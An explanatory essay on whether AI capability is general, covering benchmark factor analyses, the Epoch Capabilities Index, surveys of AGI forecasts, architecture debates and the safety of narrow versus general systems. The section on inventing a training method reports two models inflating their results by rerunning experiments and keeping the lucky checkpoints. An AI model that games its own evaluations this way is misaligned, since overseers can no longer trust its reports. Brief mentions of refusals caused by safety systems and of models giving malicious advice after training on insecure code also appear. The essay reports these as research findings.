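General models often avoid this disadvantage by calling a specialist system. A language model can run a chess engine or a weather model, just as GPT-6.2 relied on specialised protein models. Proof checkers play a similar role in mathematics, as conventional programs that apply the rules of logic and reject any step that does not follow.

Whether a language model that uses specialist tools counts as general depends on which part of the system is considered. Calling a chess engine does not make the language model itself any better at chess. But the combined system can play, and it is more general than either part if the language model can determine on its own when to call the engine, send it a suitable query and use the result sensibly. People use calculators and weather reports in the same way. If engineers have to connect a new tool for every task, much of the generality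 comes from them.

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building strong specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. Tool use partly follows this recommendation, but it gives an important role to the general model they wanted to discourage. Tool use is also limited to specialists that somebody has already built. A model that could invent and train new specialists would not have this limit.

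### How much one common factor explains

Models that score higher in mathematics usually score higher in coding too. If each skill needed its own system, one score would be of little use in predicting the other. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman likewise found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor of intelligence was responsible.

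Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, compared benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in mathematics and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in coding. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

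The median correlation between Epoch's benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage in the same analysis swaps the last two figures, but the gap is small either way.) These correlations partly result from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark covered models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the oldest and newest of these the same way. Correlations may be much lower between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

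Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for about half the variation. All the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights of similar size, so a model with a high value tended to do well across the benchmarks. When people take a set of mental tests, one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. The figure for models is approximate because Epoch filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models.

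The remaining half was mostly consistent with noise, apart from a weak second component. Models that scored high on this component were good at using computers and completing long office tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude models, which had the five highest scores, so the component became known as "Claudiness".

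*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports similar exceptions. Ho and colleagues gave each of 179 models a single number and used it to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images, while several Gemini models showed the reverse. The researchers suggest that the companies had different priorities.

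Other researchers have found more than one major factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) identified three in an earlier generation of language models: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors found depends on the models, benchmarks and statistical method used. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and warn that rankings based on combined scores contain substantial measurement noise.

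### Epoch's index and the profile of GPT-6 Astra

The work by Ho and colleagues became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the index uses a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B help to place all three benchmarks on the same scale.

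Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results at once, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing behind them. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

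Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

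Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 167 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 170 would be expected to score 57%, and one with a capability of 164 would be expected to score 43%. Astra's abilities are therefore uneven, but far less so than those of AlphaFold, which cannot write software at all.

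Gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, because the score of 161 that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 had an interval from 158 to 169. But a separate test found a similar weakness in Astra's successor. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but Kan and colleagues judged it bad at software engineering. Some of the unevenness in their results came from safety systems rather than ability, because these systems made the leading models refuse certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

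An overall score can also rise while a particular skill gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on long office tasks, mainly because its analysis was better, even though it presented its work less well.

### Why correlated scores do not prove one ability

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

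Suppose that a developer spends more every year on training in both mathematics and law, and that neither kind of training helps with the other. Its models from three successive years score 20%, 40% and 60% in mathematics, and 30%, 50% and 70% in law. The scores in the two subjects are perfectly correlated because money and time improved both. But if the developer had stopped the legal training after the first year, the score in law would have stayed at 30%. Similarly, chess players' high scores on cognitive tests may have a cause other than chess.

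Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, in which models are good at many tasks because developers train them for each one. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models of that period did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports this view, although developers might buy such data because it improves many skills at once. By contrast, early language models learned to predict ordinary text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks they had not been trained for.

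Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers could not have prepared for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so it is difficult to know which tasks are unusual. A more direct experiment would train copies of a model on different skills and measure how training on each skill affects the others.

The distinction matters most for work that no benchmark covers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

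### Inventing a training method

In October 2026 Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether general models could do original AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

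GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. The model seemed to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

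Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra did best of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so part of the difficulty was in implementing the idea.

The test covered only one invention, and the comparison was demanding because SDPO worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with mathematics, where a model can check a step in a proof almost immediately and with little computation. Judging a training method requires long experiments with noisy results. Owen and Bye expect models to improve, since recent ones did far better than those from a year earlier would have.

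## What researchers infer about artificial general intelligence

Models that solve famous mathematical problems still struggle to invent a good training method, and researchers disagree about what this implies for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but most people use it for a system that could match humans across a wide range of mental work. Some researchers think AGI needs a new kind of network, some expect larger versions of existing networks to be enough, and others think AGI has already arrived.

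### Surveys of experts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Most (76%) thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were then predicting AGI within a few years.

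Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as about large language models, but its wording, "current AI approaches", is broader and vaguer. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether further progress with them would count as scaling. Doubt about scaling also does not imply that networks need a new architecture. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the researchers behind the AAAI report saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular events. A new learning method or an external memory might fix some of these without changing the network's layers.

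The 76% may also represent fewer than 361 people, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was between these, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.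 If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who choose AI research may be unusually optimistic about it, and that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together.

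No one has a track record in predicting AGI, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Other forecasts underestimated the speed of progress. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

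Mathematics produced a bigger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, and a quarter said 30% or less. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% a year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof checkers.

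These results show that experts can badly underestimate progress in a field where computers can check answers. They are weaker evidence about occupations such as management, where good work is harder to define, so the median date of 2050 could still be right, or even too early. Opinion surveys are most useful as evidence of how much experts disagree, and cannot establish which experts are right about architecture.

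### Adaptability and world models

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, ask of any definition of AGI whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and which tasks count. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by what a system can already do. Goldfeder and colleagues consider such definitions impractical because the list of tasks to test would never end. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the ability to adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

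Speed is a limited measure of learning because it doesn't show how much experience a system needs. One system might learn a surgical procedure in an hour by making a million simulated attempts on thousands of processors, while another might need ten hours but only 20 attempts. The first is faster, but the second would be far more useful if no good simulator existed. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this difference by measuring how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful. Since their goal covers everything people can do and more, it is at least as broad as many of the definitions of AGI that they reject.

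Researchers favour self-supervised learning and world models, though they do not insist on one architecture. Self-supervised learning trains a network to predict one part of its data from another, as in the pretraining of language models, so nobody has to label the examples. A world model predicts how an action will change a situation, which lets a system compare plans before it acts.

LeCun wants these predictions to concern a compact summary of the situation rather than every pixel. His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In simplified form, training reduces

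error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

x is the current image, a is an action and y is the image that follows. E is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and P predicts the next list from the current one. In a film of a street, a network that predicts pixels loses accuracy for every misplaced leaf, while an encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the positions of the cars. To plan, the system tries different sequences of actions in P and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same numbers, so the designers have to add something to training to prevent this.

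Despite its name, JEPA is as much a training objective as an architecture. LeCun's group at Meta used ordinary vision transformers as encoders, and MuZero had already used a convolutional network to plan with a learned summary of the position. LeCun's proposal is therefore mainly about what a network should learn to predict, and it gives little support to the claim that each new task needs new layers.

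Language models have since done well by the measure that Goldfeder and colleagues chose. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of a set of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did, though no one has reported that it had JEPA-style training. LeCun's side can reply that these games use a small grid and allow only a few actions. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Success at grid games is weak evidence that a machine could pass this test, because a robot in a kitchen has to deal with continuous movement, hidden objects and mistakes that it cannot undo.

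### Adding symbols and program search

Marcus has long recommended hybrids of neural networks and rule-based programs. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay in Nautilus, describes a network that labelled an apple as an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was in front of the apple. Many researchers shared his view. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents to the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic (rule-based) techniques. It is unclear how they interpreted a percentage of techniques.

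Nobody could have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day without proof checkers, which are symbolic programs. That supports part of Marcus's case, but a language model can call proof checkers as separate tools, so this kind of hybrid system doesn't require a hybrid network.

In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet proposes a closer combination, in which a neural network guides the search for a short program that solves the problem. He offers this as an alternative to language models, which he says often give the standard answer to a well-known puzzle even after someone has changed the puzzle so that the answer is wrong. Developers correct these failures one at a time, he writes, and more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures and suggesting better answers.

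To solve a puzzle with coloured grids, the system would combine basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill", until it found a program that reproduced every example. With 50 operations, there are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, six-step programs. If a network could narrow the choice to five operations at each step, only 5⁶ = 15,625 would remain. The program found would apply its rule exactly to any new grid, but the rule might be wrong.

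Language models have since solved nearly all the puzzles in Chollet's first two tests without a separate program search. They try out and reject rules as they reason, so they may be doing a similar search in words. His complaint about patching is also weaker for private games that developers have never seen, though practice on similar games may still have helped the models.

### A direct test of a brain-inspired design

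The best way to find out whether a new architecture matters is to replace it with an ordinary one and change nothing else. In 2025 the organisation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI tests did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network from the Singapore company Sapient. Its developers reported that it scored 41% on the first ARC-AGI test with 27 million weights. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents HRM as a "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

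HRM has two parts, inspired by the different speeds at which the brain processes information. A slow planner and a fast worker take turns updating a shared internal state, and the network then produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it does not stop, it repeats the process to improve the answer. HRM also trains on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or flipped or the colours swapped. When tested, it solves several versions of the puzzle and chooses the most common answer.

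ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that the network was impressive for its size. It scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first test but only 2% on the second. The researchers then changed one element at a time, using the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two-part network with a transformer of the same size | Score at most about 5 percentage points lower |
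| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | Score 13 points higher |
| Go through the process up to eight times instead of once | Score doubles |
| Train on the 400 target puzzles only, without 560 others | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The two-part design therefore contributed little. Even HRM's small advantage over the transformer may have arisen partly because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Repeated revision mattered much more, mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass during testing.

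This doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, because feeding a network's output back into it changes how the network is connected. But the change is simple, works with an ordinary transformer, and doesn't depend on the planner and worker that had attracted so much attention. Other researchers reached the same conclusion. A paper by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, which won the top paper award in *ARC Prize 2025*, replaced the two parts with a single tiny network. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% by changing its training data and combining varied attempts.

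HRM was also far from general-purpose. When it answered a puzzle, it received an identification number in place of the puzzle's examples, and it relied on having learned what that number meant during training. It trained on the examples (though not the answers) of the same puzzles it would face in the test, and could not attempt any others. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network also depends on these numbers, and its accuracy falls to zero without the correct one. These networks show that a small system can learn a set of puzzles very efficiently, but they provide almost no evidence about how to build a general one.

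### The case for scale

The opposing view rests on the bitter lesson, named after a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He drew it from 70 years of research on problems such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He singled out search and learning as general methods that benefit from growing computing power. The lesson was bitter because researchers had often spent years building human knowledge into their systems, and that knowledge turned out not to matter.

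According to *Position* (2026), Gato's developers applied this idea to AGI in 2022, writing that scaling up data, computing power and network size could produce an agent that performs many tasks and adapts to more with little extra data. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* is more cautious. It predicts that computing power and the number of people improving algorithms will keep growing until at least 2028, and argues that the resulting systems could matter enormously whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

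The most serious objection concerns diminishing returns. *Position*, which recommends systems of cooperating agents instead of a single large model, cites research on how a language model's error falls with more computation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, roughly,

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

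However, this formula measures how well a model predicts text, and a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large improvement in what the model can do. Developers also found other ways to use computation, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the formula does not cover. These additions make it harder to say what "scale is enough" means, and if every successful new idea counts as scaling, no result could refute the claim.

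Sutton does not regard language models as a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they depend on human text, and argued that agents should learn from their own experience. Some leaders of AI companies are not committed to scale alone either. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of their remarks, quotes Hassabis as saying that about half of his company's effort goes into scaling, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as admitting that "it's hard to know what we need".

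The record since 2019 supports Sutton on the main point of this dispute. General networks took over many tasks for which researchers had once designed special systems, without a new architecture for each one. Sutton argues for whatever general method makes the best use of computation, and a future architecture may use it better than the transformer does.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2023 the Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went further in the February 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Their conclusion that it does is reasonable if the standard is an ordinary person's breadth and competence. No individual is an expert in every field, so it would be odd to require such expertise of a machine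 before calling it generally intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues treat the article as an example of the confusion caused by a vague term. They reply that language ability is not enough for intelligence, and that people adapt well to places they have never seen, such as the unfamiliar kitchen in Wozniak's coffee test. *Position* also notes that very few researchers are fully satisfied with any single model, even for coding. This objection is weaker, because few employers are fully satisfied with any single employee either.

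A better reason for doubt is that current models have a different pattern of abilities from any human. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably also remember last week's work and learn from it. A language model may not do this unless someone stores its notes or trains it again. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. AGI has therefore not arrived by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, though it probably has by a standard based on breadth alone. The two sides disagree more about which abilities the term should require than about what the models can do.

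### Whether capability sets the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the arrival of AGI matters less than this debate suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital, for instance, might need new rules on liability, new training and new records before it could rely on a system that already makes accurate diagnoses. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

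The main challenge to this view is that AI could speed up the changes. New companies can organise their work around AI from the start, without waiting for older ones to adapt. 80,000 Hours expects AI systems to contribute to AI research and robotics, so that progress in one area would speed up progress in others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

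The gap they describe also complicates their argument that slow organisations hold back the use of models. If models still do open-ended work badly, that is one reason they are not used more for it. Slow organisations better explain low use in fields where a system already works well.

### Many narrow services or one general system

The dispute over generality also affects how people can make AI safe. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI need not be a single general agent. He expected developers to create many services, each performing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One would help develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task. He called this comprehensive AI services. Since each service would have a limited job and limited resources, none would need broad, long-term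 goals.

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished between systems that developers train separately for each task and systems that can do new tasks with little or no extra training. He compared the first approach to electricity, a general technology that still requires engineers to design each application. He doubted that training for each task would work for jobs such as running a company, because nobody can provide millions of practice runs that each last several years. A system would have to learn such a job by generalising from other experience. Ngo saw early signs of this kind of generalisation in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which performed language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

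The weights of today's language models resemble Ngo's general systems because one set can write software, play chess and learn an unfamiliar game from its own notes. The products built on them often look more like Drexler's services, with a limited set of tools, a fixed job and a conversation that ends. Specialist systems such as hurricane models match his description even better, as do the combinations of specialists that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

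Safety tests can establish less about a general model than about a specialised one. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have only a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing so, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only if later cases resemble the tests. A hospital can check whether they do for a network that reads one kind of scan from one type of machine. Users of a general model constantly invent new tasks, so no sample of old tasks can represent everything they will use it for.

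Narrow and general systems also tend to fail differently. A narrow system usually just does its job badly outside its training conditions, as KataGo did when it lost large rings of stones. A general system may remain competent in a new situation but use its competence in ways its developers did not intend. For example, models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice. Such effects can weaken with distance from the training data, but developers still have to look for them far beyond the task they trained the model on.

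Drexler's approach still offers practical protection. A developer can limit which tools a model may use, how long it runs and what it remembers afterwards. These limits restrict what the model can do but leave its weights as general as before, so a customer-service assistant built on a general model can probably still write code if a user finds a way to ask for it. Where a small specialist network performs well enough, it is easier to test and harder to misuse because it never learned unrelated skills such as coding.
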